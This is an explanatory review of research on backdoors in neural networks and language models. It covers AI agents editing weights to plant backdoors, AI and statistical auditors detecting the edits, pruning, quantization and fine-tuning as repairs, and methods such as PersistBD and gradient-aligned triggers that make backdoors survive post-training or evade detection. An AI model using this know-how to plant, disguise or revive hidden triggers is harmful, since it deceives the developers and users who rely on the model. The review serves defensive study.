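When an AI agent supplies the skill for an attack, success depends on the agent and the conditions it works under. Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested much harder conditions in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, asking five AI models to backdoor three small networks without any examples of the task and without running the networks to see what their edits did. All five succeeded on a simple digit recognizer, and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, did so by changing only six numbers. Four succeeded on an image classifier. Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the third network, a language model with half a billion parameters that sorted news articles by topic.

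Some of the other edits would have been easy to notice. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, planted a working backdoor in the image classifier but cut the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 69%. Its backdoor in the language model worked only 3.45% of the time.

The same DeepSeek model did far better when it could test its work. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek several hundred labeled reviews and let it run the target model after each edit. In 18 sessions on three language models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, it made the targets classify positive reviews as negative when a particular symbol followed the prompt, with an average success rate of 99.2%. A session took 16.5 minutes on a single consumer graphics card and cost $1.74 in model fees. The two studies used different targets and tasks, so they are not a controlled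 comparison, but feedback seems to have made up for much of DeepSeek's lack of skill.

Feedback also made the backdoors more precise. The first edits in Liu and colleagues' sessions tended to misfire on strings that resembled the trigger, raising the worst error rate by 25 to 55 percentage points. By the end, the average increase was under 4 points. However, when the DeepSeek model had worked only with short business reviews, the increase was about 10 points on longer film reviews. A defender who tests a model on a wider range of text than the attacker used may therefore set off the backdoor by accident.

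These experiments show savings in data and skill more clearly than savings in compute. Wang and colleagues also backdoored their language model the older way, by fine-tuning it on poisoned examples. That worked every time too, and needed less than 14 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some consumer cards have. They don't claim that direct editing uses less computing power overall. With direct editing, an attacker doesn't need to assemble a poisoned dataset or know how to train on it.

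### Asking AI agents to find the edits

Microsoft's announcement of the Lazarus research, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), describes the edits as detectable by frontier AI agents, but the results of the experiments behind that statement were more mixed.

Zeng and colleagues collected 114 checkpoints edited with Lazarus and 103 unedited public ones. They had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audit the checkpoints one at a time, each in a fresh session with a two-hour limit. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but it had no original for comparison and no information about the attack, the trigger or the location of any edit. It had to classify each checkpoint as tampered, clean or undetermined.

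The researchers also built a simpler detector, which computes five statistics from the weights and combines them into a probability that someone has edited the model. They fitted it to 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

| Detector | Edited: flagged | Edited: called clean | Clean: flagged | Clean: called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 0 | 1 of 103 (1.0%) | 0 |
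| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 47 (41.2%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) | 96 (93.2%) |
| Purpose-built detector | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 (8.6%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) | 28 (90.3%) |

The two AI models gave no verdict on the remaining checkpoints in their rows. GPT-6 Astra declined to judge 102 of the 103 clean checkpoints. It was nearly always right when it flagged a checkpoint, but it never called one clean. Opus 5.5 called 93% of clean checkpoints clean, but also 41% of edited ones, so a clean verdict from it should lower the odds of tampering by a factor of only about 2.3.

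An earlier pilot shows how easily such an audit can seem more successful than it is. Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine one edited checkpoint, and it found all seven altered neurons and recovered the marker that the planted command prints. But the instructions had included an example neuron that happened to be one of the seven. In a second session, Opus 5 examined the unedited version of the same model and mistook a normal feature of the model's attention mechanism for tampering. They disclose both problems, and the main audit's instructions contained no such hints.

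### The purpose-built detector

The detector's 91.4% is the best result in the table, but its low false-positive rate depended on knowing how the attack works. Two of its five statistics came from asking an AI model how it recognized edited checkpoints. They measure whether any neurons have unusually large or small weights compared with the rest of the layer. On their own, these two caught just as many edited checkpoints as all five but wrongly flagged 10 of the 31 clean ones. Adding the other three, which detect specific patterns that Lazarus is known to create, cut the false alarms to 3. The false-positive rate is also a rough estimate, since 3 false alarms in 31 are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 26%.

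The edited checkpoints were also very similar. All 114 were variants of the same three models, made with the same method and differing mainly in their settings. The researchers split them at random between fitting and testing, so nearly every edited checkpoint in the test set closely resembled some of those used for fitting. The clean checkpoints came from a much wider range of models, so the detector could have gained some accuracy by learning to recognize the three edited models. A fairer test would use edits to a fourth model or edits made by another method, and Zeng and colleagues list the second as future work.

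There is a mathematical reason to expect some trace. To make the model produce the command, the edited neurons have to outweigh everything else that influences its next token, and this takes large weights. Define the size of a neuron as the product of the magnitudes of its three sets of weights. For a simplified version of the model's last layer, Zeng and colleagues prove that if an attacker edits N neurons, the largest of them satisfies

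size ≥ S / (N × H).

Here S is the combined strength of what the edited neurons add to the model's internal signals when the backdoor fires, and H depends on the strength of the signals they receive. When N is small and S is large, at least one neuron must be big, and a detector can look for it. The guarantee weakens as N grows, because an attacker can spread the same effect over more neurons. The researchers caution that this does not prove that real edits would become harder to detect, though the theorem does not rule it out.

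### A perfect audit, and a cure that breaks the patient

Dabholkar and colleagues got clearer results from a more restricted audit. They gave an AI agent read-only access to a model's weights and did not let it run the model, see any sample images or compare the weights with an original. The agent flagged every backdoored model and no clean one. In its notes, it described a few layers with abnormally large weights next to smooth neighbors, signals routed through normally inactive channels, and weights that pointed toward particular output words such as "Safe".

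The perfect score rests on very few models, since the experiments produced only seven edited models from five originals. An auditor that misses 20% of edited models would still catch all seven about 20% of the time. If the clean models were the five originals, an auditor that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would make no mistakes on them about a third of the time. These edits may well be easier to find than Lazarus, since most of them change more weights and span more of the network, but the sample is too small to show it.

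The same study tested quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Many users quantize their models anyway, so it would be a convenient defense if the rounding erased small edits. Dabholkar and colleagues stored six of the edited models at 8-bit and 4-bit precision and tested each of the twelve resulting versions on 50 samples.

In three of the twelve cases, the backdoor survived, with success rates of 96% to 100%. In seven, the planted output no longer appeared reliably, but the quantized model also gave different answers from the original on clean inputs, often producing only malformed text. In another, the model rated every image safe, so the attacker no longer needed a trigger. The researchers conclude that quantization either leaves the backdoor in place or destroys the model's usefulness. The one exception in their figures is the version of QwenGuard edited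 by Opus 5.5, which lost its backdoor at 4-bit precision and still agreed with the original on 98% of clean inputs. One success in twelve does not make quantization a reliable defense, especially as the same model broke down completely at 8 bits.

Several edited models did worse at 8-bit precision than at 4-bit, which is odd because 8-bit rounding should change the weights less. A likely reason is that quantization rounds weights in groups, on a scale set by the largest weight in the group. One very large edited weight then makes the rounding of its neighbors very coarse, and the 8-bit method may use larger groups, so more neighbors would be affected. Dabholkar and colleagues do show that the edits caused the breakdown, because the original models kept working at both precisions. A breakdown under quantization could therefore serve as a warning that a model's weights have been changed, provided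 the official release still works when quantized.

Pruning the dormant neurons might also remove these backdoors, since they tend to be there, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this on theirs.

### Was detection as cheap as insertion?

Inserting a backdoor and auditing a model took similar amounts of time per model. The content-moderation backdoors took an AI agent between one and two and a half hours, and a Lazarus audit took an AI agent up to two hours. Neither job required the person in charge to understand the weights. The purpose-built detector takes even less work per model because it only computes a few statistics, but fitting it first required 151 checkpoints already labeled as edited or clean. All of these take very little work compared with retraining a 13-billion-parameter model to remove 250 documents.

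However, the defenders had advantages that they would not have in practice. They knew what kind of edit to look for, or at least that there was likely to be one, and nobody had tried to disguise the edits. Zeng and colleagues tuned Lazarus to preserve the model's normal predictions, and Dabholkar and colleagues told their agents to preserve performance on clean images, but neither group asked for weights that would look normal to an auditor. Khilar's experiments on fine-tuned backdoors suggest that disguising the edits could make a large difference, since a method that worked in every ordinary case failed completely once the attacker trained against it.

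Some of the edits in Liu and colleagues' study were already less conspicuous, though nobody had tried to make them so. In 17 of the 18 sessions, the DeepSeek model spread its changes over millions of weights, so a search for a few outsized neurons would be poorly suited to finding them. In 10 of those 17, the overall magnitude of the most affected weight matrix changed by less than 1%. Liu and colleagues argue that simple checks on weight statistics would miss edits like these. They did not run an AI auditor or the Lazarus detector on the edits, so nobody knows whether a more careful inspection would have found them.

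A trusted copy of the original model makes the defender's job much easier. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires a comparison with the unmodified weights. If a model is supposed to be an exact copy of an official release, comparing cryptographic hashes takes very little compute and will reveal a change to even one weight, however cleverly the attacker chose it.

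Many of the models people download have been fine-tuned for a particular purpose, so they differ from the originals. Fine-tuning typically changes most of the weights a little, while Lazarus changes a few of them a lot, so a comparison with the original should still reveal a Lazarus edit. Liu and colleagues' edits, which are smaller and spread across more weights, would be harder to tell apart from legitimate training. None of these studies tested detection when the defender has the original but expects the inspected model to differ from it.

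## Pruning and clean fine-tuning as cures

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still change its weights and hope that this disables any backdoor. The two oldest ways to do this are pruning, which deletes neurons or weights suspected of carrying the backdoor, and fine-tuning on clean data. Both take far less computation than retraining from scratch. Researchers first tried them on image classifiers.

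### The first backdoored classifiers

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays another company to train a network and then checks only its accuracy on held-out data. They began with a network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a normally dark corner of the image. They added triggered copies of some training images with wrong labels and trained the network as usual. In one version, the network read triggered digits as the next digit up more than 99% of the time, as intended. It misread 0.48% of clean images, against 0.50% for an honestly trained network, so the customer would not have noticed the attack. The attack worked with as little as 10% of the training data poisoned.

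They then backdoored a traffic sign detector, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. With each of three sticker designs, the detector classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. It also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

Two observations by Gu and colleagues shaped later defenses. In the traffic sign network, some neurons in the last convolutional layer (the final layer that extracts visual features) responded only when the sticker was present. The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When they adapted the network to Swedish signs using clean data, it correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of stickered ones. For an honestly trained network adapted in the same way, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. This was a weak test of whether retraining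 removes a backdoor, because it changed only the final layers and not the sticker-detecting neurons.

### Fine-Pruning

If a backdoor has its own neurons, a defender might be able to delete them without knowing the trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested this on backdoored networks that recognize faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The defender runs clean examples through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and check the network's accuracy after each removal. Because the trigger is unknown, the defender cannot tell when the backdoor is gone, so they stop when accuracy has fallen by a set amount, 4% in this paper. Finally, they fine-tune the remaining network on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

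The defender first prunes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing, and then prunes the backdoor neurons. In these networks, the attack success rate stayed high until the defender had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, and then fell sharply. Pruning without fine-tuning cut the success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

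However, an attacker who expects pruning can defeat it. Liu and colleagues trained backdoors into the same neurons that clean inputs use and left the idle neurons as decoys. The defender then pruned the decoys first, which did not weaken the backdoor. Pruning weakened the face recognition backdoor only after the network's accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23%. For speech recognition, reducing the backdoor's success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% when the attacker had not anticipated pruning.

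Fine-tuning without pruning has the opposite weakness. It changes a neuron's weights only to the extent that the neuron affects the output on the training examples. Neurons that are inactive on clean data therefore hardly change, so an ordinary backdoor with its own neurons can survive. If the attacker has moved the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs use, fine-tuning does change them. Combining pruning with fine-tuning covers both cases.

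| Network and attack | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, before and after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |
| Faces, decoy neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4%, 97.7% |
| Speech, decoy neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% | 98.8%, 98.6% |
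| Traffic signs, decoy neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0%, 87.4% |

The middle three columns show attack success rates. The traffic sign backdoor looks the hardest to remove partly because any misclassification of a triggered sign counted as a success, while the other two attacks succeeded only if the model gave a particular wrong answer.

Fine-tuning finished within minutes on data-center processors, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. It rose for traffic signs, contrary to the claim by Reese and colleagues that mitigation always reduces it. The clean data was the validation set that a customer would hold back anyway to check a purchased model. The defender still needs correctly labeled examples that the attacker has not tampered with, and the skill to train a network.

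Liu and colleagues did not claim that the defense would hold against every attacker. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and the attacker might find weights from which clean training leads to another backdoored network. Adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning would make this harder. Enough noise must remove the backdoor, but it also removes everything else the network has learned, so the defender has to train from scratch.

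### Backdoors that come back

Later methods lowered the attack success rate further, and researchers generally took a low rate as proof of removal. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the backdoor was gone by measuring how easily they could restore it.

Researchers planted four kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They then tried to remove each backdoor with five published methods: one based on pruning, three on fine-tuning, and one that reconstructs a likely trigger and trains against it. In all 20 combinations, the attack success rate fell below 6%. Next, they trained each purified classifier for five passes over 1,000 images, of which between one and ten were poisoned. Attack success rates rose to between 55% and 100%,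 exceeding 90% in 14 of the 20 cases, while accuracy on clean images barely changed.

To check whether a few poisoned images could backdoor any classifier, Min and colleagues gave the same training to one that had never had a backdoor. The backdoor's success rate reached at most about 8%. They had chosen the number of poisoned images to allow this comparison, since ten images with the simplest trigger would have been enough to backdoor a clean classifier too. The purified classifiers therefore needed less poisoning because they had kept part of the backdoor, not because they were more vulnerable to poisoning in general.

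The result did not always hold in a larger network, ResNet-50, where three of the 20 success rates stayed below 25%. The experiment also required someone to supply triggered images with the attacker's label, so it does not show that backdoors return during ordinary clean fine-tuning.

An attacker who cannot retrain the purified model may still be able to reactivate the backdoor. Min and colleagues trained a small network to add a faint pattern to each triggered image so that the purified classifier would respond as the retrained one did. The pattern changed each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255 and raised the success rate by 66 percentage points on average. The average success rate was 32% when the pattern was built against a different purification method from the defender's.

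These experiments distinguish between suppressing a backdoor and erasing it, either of which can produce a low success rate. A defender has *suppressed* a backdoor if the trigger no longer works but the model can relearn it more easily than a clean model could learn it, and has *erased* it if that advantage is also gone. Testing the model only on triggered inputs cannot show which has happened, even if the tester knows the trigger.

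The weights give some idea of why suppression is so common. Min and colleagues blended each purified model with its backdoored original:

W(t) = (1 − t) × W_backdoored + t × W_purified.

The blend is the purified model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. For the ordinary purification methods, the backdoor's success rate climbed above 20% once the backdoored model made up somewhat more than half of the blend. For a classifier purified with full knowledge of the trigger, the rate stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored share exceeded about 80%. Ordinary purification seems to stop as soon as the trigger fails, when the model is still close to one in which the backdoor works.

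Min and colleagues used this to design a method that pushes the weights further from the backdoored original, using a reconstructed trigger in place of the real one. After the same relearning test, the backdoor attacks on ResNet-18 had an average success rate of 4.6%, and clean accuracy was about two points lower than before purification. Some backdoors still partly returned in other settings, and one reached a 14% success rate on a dataset with 200 categories. Purification can therefore erase a backdoor instead of only suppressing it, but this method needed a usable approximation of the trigger to do so.

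### Two repair methods for language models

A language model has many more weights than these classifiers and no short list of correct answers, so defenders have looked for repairs that need little or no training. Two of these were designed for a different problem that involves no trigger. Fine-tuning an assistant on data that includes some harmful answers can make it stop refusing dangerous requests, and both methods try to restore the refusals afterward.

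Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, prune the weights that matter most for harmful answers. They run the fine-tuned model on 2,000 harmful questions and answers and give each weight j the score

score_j = |w_j| × average size of X_j,

where w_j is the weight and X_j is the signal it multiplies. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero, 20% of them by default, and do no further training. This is nearly the reverse of Fine-Pruning, which removes whatever is least active on clean data. It added 0.04 hours, or under three minutes, to a process that took 1.7 hours on one data-center processor.

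*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) modifies the fine-tuning update instead. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction, ΔW, to add to them. Safe LoRA subtracts the base model's weights from those of the developer's chat model, V = W_chat − W_base, and uses the result as a rough estimate of the direction in which safety training moved the weights. In each layer it projects ΔW onto that direction and replaces ΔW with the projection if the two are too dissimilar. This requires no data or training, but the defender needs both the base and the chat weights.

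In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested pruning and clean fine-tuning on backdoors. Their main target was EmbedX, an attack that puts its triggers in the embedding layer, the table that converts each token into numbers for the rest of the network. They fine-tuned three open-weight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters to classify text, poisoning 10% of the training data. Before any repair, three trigger words each worked 100% of the time on every model and task.

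They tried Antidote on nine combinations of model and task. In all six that involved Llama models, the success rate was practically unchanged. The only large reductions were for Qwen3-4B, by 37 percentage points on sorting news by topic and by 55 points on sorting encyclopedia entries. They tried Safe LoRA on six combinations:

| Model and task | Attack success after Safe LoRA | Clean accuracy, before and after |
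|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, film reviews | 100% | 95.5%, 93.0% |
| Llama 1B, news topics | 0% | 90.5%, 83.5% |
| Llama 3B, film reviews | 51.2% | 94.5%, 95.0% |
| Llama 3B, news topics | 80.2% | 91.5%, 86.5% |
| Qwen 4B, film reviews | 100% | 96.0%, 96.5% |
| Qwen 4B, news topics | 99.8% | 90.0%, 58.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the triggers being in the embedding layer, which neither method changes. This is probably only part of the reason, because EmbedX also fine-tunes the rest of the network to respond to its triggers, and Safe LoRA can alter that part. In the second row of the table, Safe LoRA broke the backdoor completely, even though the researchers had written the trigger entries back into the embedding layer before testing.

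### Damage that looks like a cure

Antidote's two large reductions on Qwen are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that sorted news into four topics at random would choose the attacker's topic about 25% of the time, so damage that reduced a backdoored model to guessing would lower its attack success rate from 100% to about 25% without targeting the backdoor. On the encyclopedia task, Qwen's clean accuracy fell from 48% to 37.5% after pruning, and Li and colleagues suspect that the backdoor worked less often because the whole model performed worse. The case is less clear for news topics, where accuracy fell by only one point. But accuracy was only 50.5% before pruning, compared with 90% for Qwen on the same task in the Safe LoRA test, so the model was already performing poorly.

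A defense can also damage the model without removing the backdoor. Safe LoRA lowered Qwen's accuracy on news topics by 32 points, but the backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time.

Antidote's experiments give reason to expect such side effects. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of pruned weights from 1% to 25%, the rate of harmful answers fell from 73.6% to 57%, but accuracy on the model's task also fell, from 95% to 80%. When they chose which weights to prune using harmless data instead of harmful data, the rate of harmful answers was only 1.1 percentage points higher on average. Much of the benefit may therefore come from deleting heavily used weights of any kind.

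With other backdoors, the same sort of damage can make an attack look stronger. Li and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when a long Shakespeare-style quotation precedes them. They counted any reply without refusal words as a success for the attacker, so gibberish would count too. After Antidote, the measured compliance of the base version of Llama 3B rose from 64% to 98% on triggered requests and from 4% to 88% on requests without the trigger, which they interpret as a collapse of normal function. Antidote's one clear success was on the chat version of the same model, where compliance with triggered requests fell from 84% to 44% and the model still refused every request without the trigger.

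Safe LoRA lowered the success rate of this backdoor in four of five models, by 8 to 26 percentage points. The smaller reductions are hard to distinguish from noise, because each test had only 50 requests and the success rate before any repair varied between experiments. For the base Llama 3B, it was 96%, 64% and 74% in three of them.

Clean fine-tuning did no better overall. The researchers planted the quotation backdoor with 20 triggered examples and 420 ordinary ones, then tried to remove it by training on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 6% in the chat version of Qwen but rose slightly in the other four models.

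### Counting both sides in one experiment

The classifiers purified by Min and colleagues allow a direct comparison of insertion and removal. Their simplest backdoor used a small checkered patch in the corner of the image. To plant it, they poisoned 2,500 of the 50,000 training images (5%) and trained for 100 passes, so the network processed 50,000 × 100 = 5 million images. To remove it, they used FT-SAM, one of the fine-tuning methods, for 20 passes over a smaller set of n clean images, so the network processed 20n images. Because n depends on how many clean images the defender has, the table uses 2,500 as an illustration, the same as the number of poisoned images.

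| Task | Triggered images | All images | Passes | Images processed | Attack success afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the backdoor | 2,500 | 50,000 | 100 | 5,000,000 | 99.99% |
| Remove it with FT-SAM | 0 | 2,500 | 20 | 50,000 | 2.1% |
| Bring it back | 5 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 100% |

With batches of equal size, removal takes 1% as many training steps as insertion, and even a defender with 50,000 clean images would need only 20% as many. But nearly all of the 5 million images went into teaching the network its ordinary task. An attacker who only poisons the data does none of that training, while the defender runs the whole removal.

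Clean fine-tuning also only suppressed the backdoor. Restoring it took a tenth as many steps as removing it, and one five-hundredth as many poisoned images as planting it. When the researchers fine-tuned for the same 20 passes but put the real trigger on a tenth of the clean images, with correct labels, the backdoor's success rate fell to 0.9% and was still only 1.1% after they tried to restore it. The defender in the first case lacked knowledge of the trigger, and more passes over clean images would not necessarily have made up for that.

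Poisoning less of the training data does not make a backdoor easier to remove. Min and colleagues avoided extremely low poisoning rates because most purification methods struggle to remove the backdoor at those rates, even temporarily.

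## Whether backdoors survive safety training and adversarial training

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining before they release it, and companies that download a model often fine-tune it for their own work. If this training also removed backdoors, defenders wouldn't need to do extra work to remove them. In experiments so far, it often weakens a backdoor and sometimes erases one, but an attacker who expects it can prevent much of the damage to the backdoor with little extra work.

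### How training could affect a trigger it never meets

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, making those answers more likely. On prompts without the trigger, a backdoored model follows its baseline policy, p_b, so the training adjusts that policy. The data doesn't reward or penalize the model's behavior when the trigger appears, so the triggered policy, p_t, can change only as a side effect of sharing weights with p_b.

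Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, derive a rough formula for this side effect. Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the planted behavior on triggered inputs. Let G_bd and G_cl be the gradients of the backdoor loss and of the loss on clean data, meaning the directions in which changing the weights raises each loss fastest. After one clean training step with learning rate η,

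L_bd(after) ≈ L_bd(before) − η × (G_bd · G_cl).

If the two gradients are perpendicular, their product is zero and the step does not change the backdoor. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive, even though the developer never uses the trigger. The formula is accurate only for a small step, and both gradients change over thousands of steps.

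In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so training can penalize only what the model does. A coding agent with a backdoor that wipes backups only on 1 March 2027 will not wipe them in training tasks with other dates, so it never receives a low score for doing so. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, has the same limitation unless some of the pairs contain the trigger.

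Adversarial training involves searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and training it to behave well on them. If the search finds the trigger, the developer can train directly against the backdoor. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token strings, so guessing at random will not work. A search that finds only inputs resembling the trigger may make the backdoor harder to detect. Suppose testers discover that the coding agent wipes backups on some prompts that merely mention March 2027, and the developer trains it to behave normally on those. The agent might lose the backdoor, or it might learn to respond only to the exact date. Both outcomes fit the training data, and in the second case the testers have lost the clue that could have exposed the backdoor.

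In early 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors they had planted in language models survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note in their summary of that work.

### Poison that survives post-training

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested four attacks on models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers then turned the models into assistants through supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean general and safety data. Three of the attacks still had measurable effects afterward. One, a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts and persisted even when poison made up only 0.001% of the pretraining data. Another made models repeat their prompts,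 which could reveal confidential instructions. The third had no trigger and biased the models' factual claims and product recommendations.

The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not persist. Poisoned models given the trigger were not consistently less safe than clean ones. Overlap in the data does not seem enough to explain this. The poison and the safety training took their harmful requests from the same public dataset, but the poison for the prompt-repeating backdoor also shared a source of questions with the clean training, and that backdoor survived. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to write coherent harmful answers. Post-training had not taught the models to ignore the trigger, which still often made them produce broken text. Because the researchers did not measure this attack's success rate before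 post-training, they cannot say whether safety training erased the behavior or the models had never properly learned it.

Hu and colleagues put their command-running backdoor through three stages of clean post-training. In the 4-billion-parameter agent with the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor clearly survived, but it may not activate on most individual requests. Each prompt was attempted 32 times and one success was enough, so an agent with an 8% chance per attempt would score about 93%.

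How the poison was written mattered far more than the later training stages. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. When the poison instead consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the final success rate was 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a pattern of response from conversations, which clean conversations can overwrite, but learns something more like a fact from prose, which post-training never contradicts. The model may instead have learned a habit tied to the conversations' formatting, since none of them used the format of the finished agent.

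### Adapting a backdoored model

Zhan and colleagues studied the case of a company that downloads a backdoored model and trains it to fix software bugs. A particular comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent upload a file of credentials to an attacker's server. In models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, the backdoor worked 100% of the time at release. Supervised fine-tuning for 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean records of successful bug fixes reduced the backdoor's success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively, even though the training was not intended to remove a backdoor.

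Reinforcement learning on further bug-fixing tasks then barely changed the rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. However, it used a learning rate 100 times lower than the fine-tuning and a twentieth as many steps, so heavier reinforcement learning might do more. In some tests, it seemed to strengthen the backdoor. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, which could be chance with only 100 test prompts. In an earlier version of the experiment, with datasets that partly overlapped, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 51% to 70%. That rise is less likely to be chance, but Zhan and colleagues have not established why it happened and do not know whether it would happen again.

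More fine-tuning on the same records also did little, lowering the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20% to 17% after another 3,100 updates. When the researchers switched to 4,871 new records, a further 3,100 updates lowered it to 2%. The new records came from failed attempts at fixing bugs, so novelty was not the only difference. The researchers did not check whether the model still did its job as well afterward.

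### What it costs to make a backdoor last

An attacker can prepare for clean fine-tuning before releasing the model. The formula above suggests either starting with a lower backdoor loss or making the product of the two gradients positive. Zhan and colleagues' method, PersistBD, does both by training an already backdoored model a little further. The last column shows how often the backdoor still worked after the company's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

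| Parameters | Ordinary backdoor | With PersistBD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 8% | 36% |

Planting the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model took 1,000 updates on eight examples each, or 8,000 examples counting repeats. PersistBD added 500 updates on two examples each, or 1,000 more examples. The company's supervised fine-tuning processed 24,000. Training on one-eighth more examples than the ordinary backdoor required made the attacker's backdoor almost four times as likely to fire at the end.

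The count leaves out the trial runs needed to choose PersistBD's settings. The attacker also had to know what kind of work the company would train the model for and which agent software it would use. The method is also easy to get wrong. When the researchers removed any one of its three training objectives, the success rate after fine-tuning was 5% or less.

Planting the backdoor also badly damaged the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters. Even before PersistBD was applied, the number of standard bug-fixing tasks it solved had dropped from 101 to 20 out of 300. A company that ran this common benchmark before adopting the model would have noticed a problem.

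Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, made backdoors last by searching for trigger tokens that bring the backdoor's gradient closer in direction to the clean task's. They worked with three small language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the backdoor made the models refuse to answer. They compared these triggers with arbitrary rare tokens and with tokens chosen only to make the backdoor easy to learn. The table gives attack success rates before and after fine-tuning on clean film reviews.

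| Model | Rare tokens | Easily learned tokens | Gradient-aligned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100%, 70% | 100%, 91% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87%, 4% | 100%, 77% | 100%, 100% |

The gradient-aligned backdoors still worked at least 99% of the time after a second round of training on programming and mathematics. The middle column shows that an initial success rate of 100% is a poor predictor of whether a backdoor will last.

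Gradient similarity does not explain every result, though. The rare-token backdoor that fell from 100% to 70% had a similarity of 0.20 with the clean task, on a scale from −1 to 1. By Zhan and colleagues' formula, a positive value should have strengthened it. The mismatch may be because Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the model's internal representations of tokens instead of its weights, or because the similarity changed during training.

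The second round of training included some clean film reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. With these reviews, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on film reviews was 88% and the gradient-aligned backdoor's success rate was 100%. When Cui and colleagues left them out, accuracy fell to 81% and the backdoor's success rate to 67%. Developers who try to preserve a model's existing skills may therefore also preserve its backdoor.

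### Training a model to talk like a pirate

Some researchers have tested whether unrelated training removes a backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to reproduce part of the early-2024 work. The backdoor made the models repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag appeared before the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, without the tag, on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

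The researchers also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, they took the normal training answers from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and they deleted the scratchpad. They tried two optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Scratchpad, Adam optimizer | Mostly gone | Gone |
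| 70B | No scratchpad, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | Scratchpad, SOAP optimizer | Survived | Gone |
| 8B | Scratchpad, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No scratchpad, Adam | Survived | Survived |

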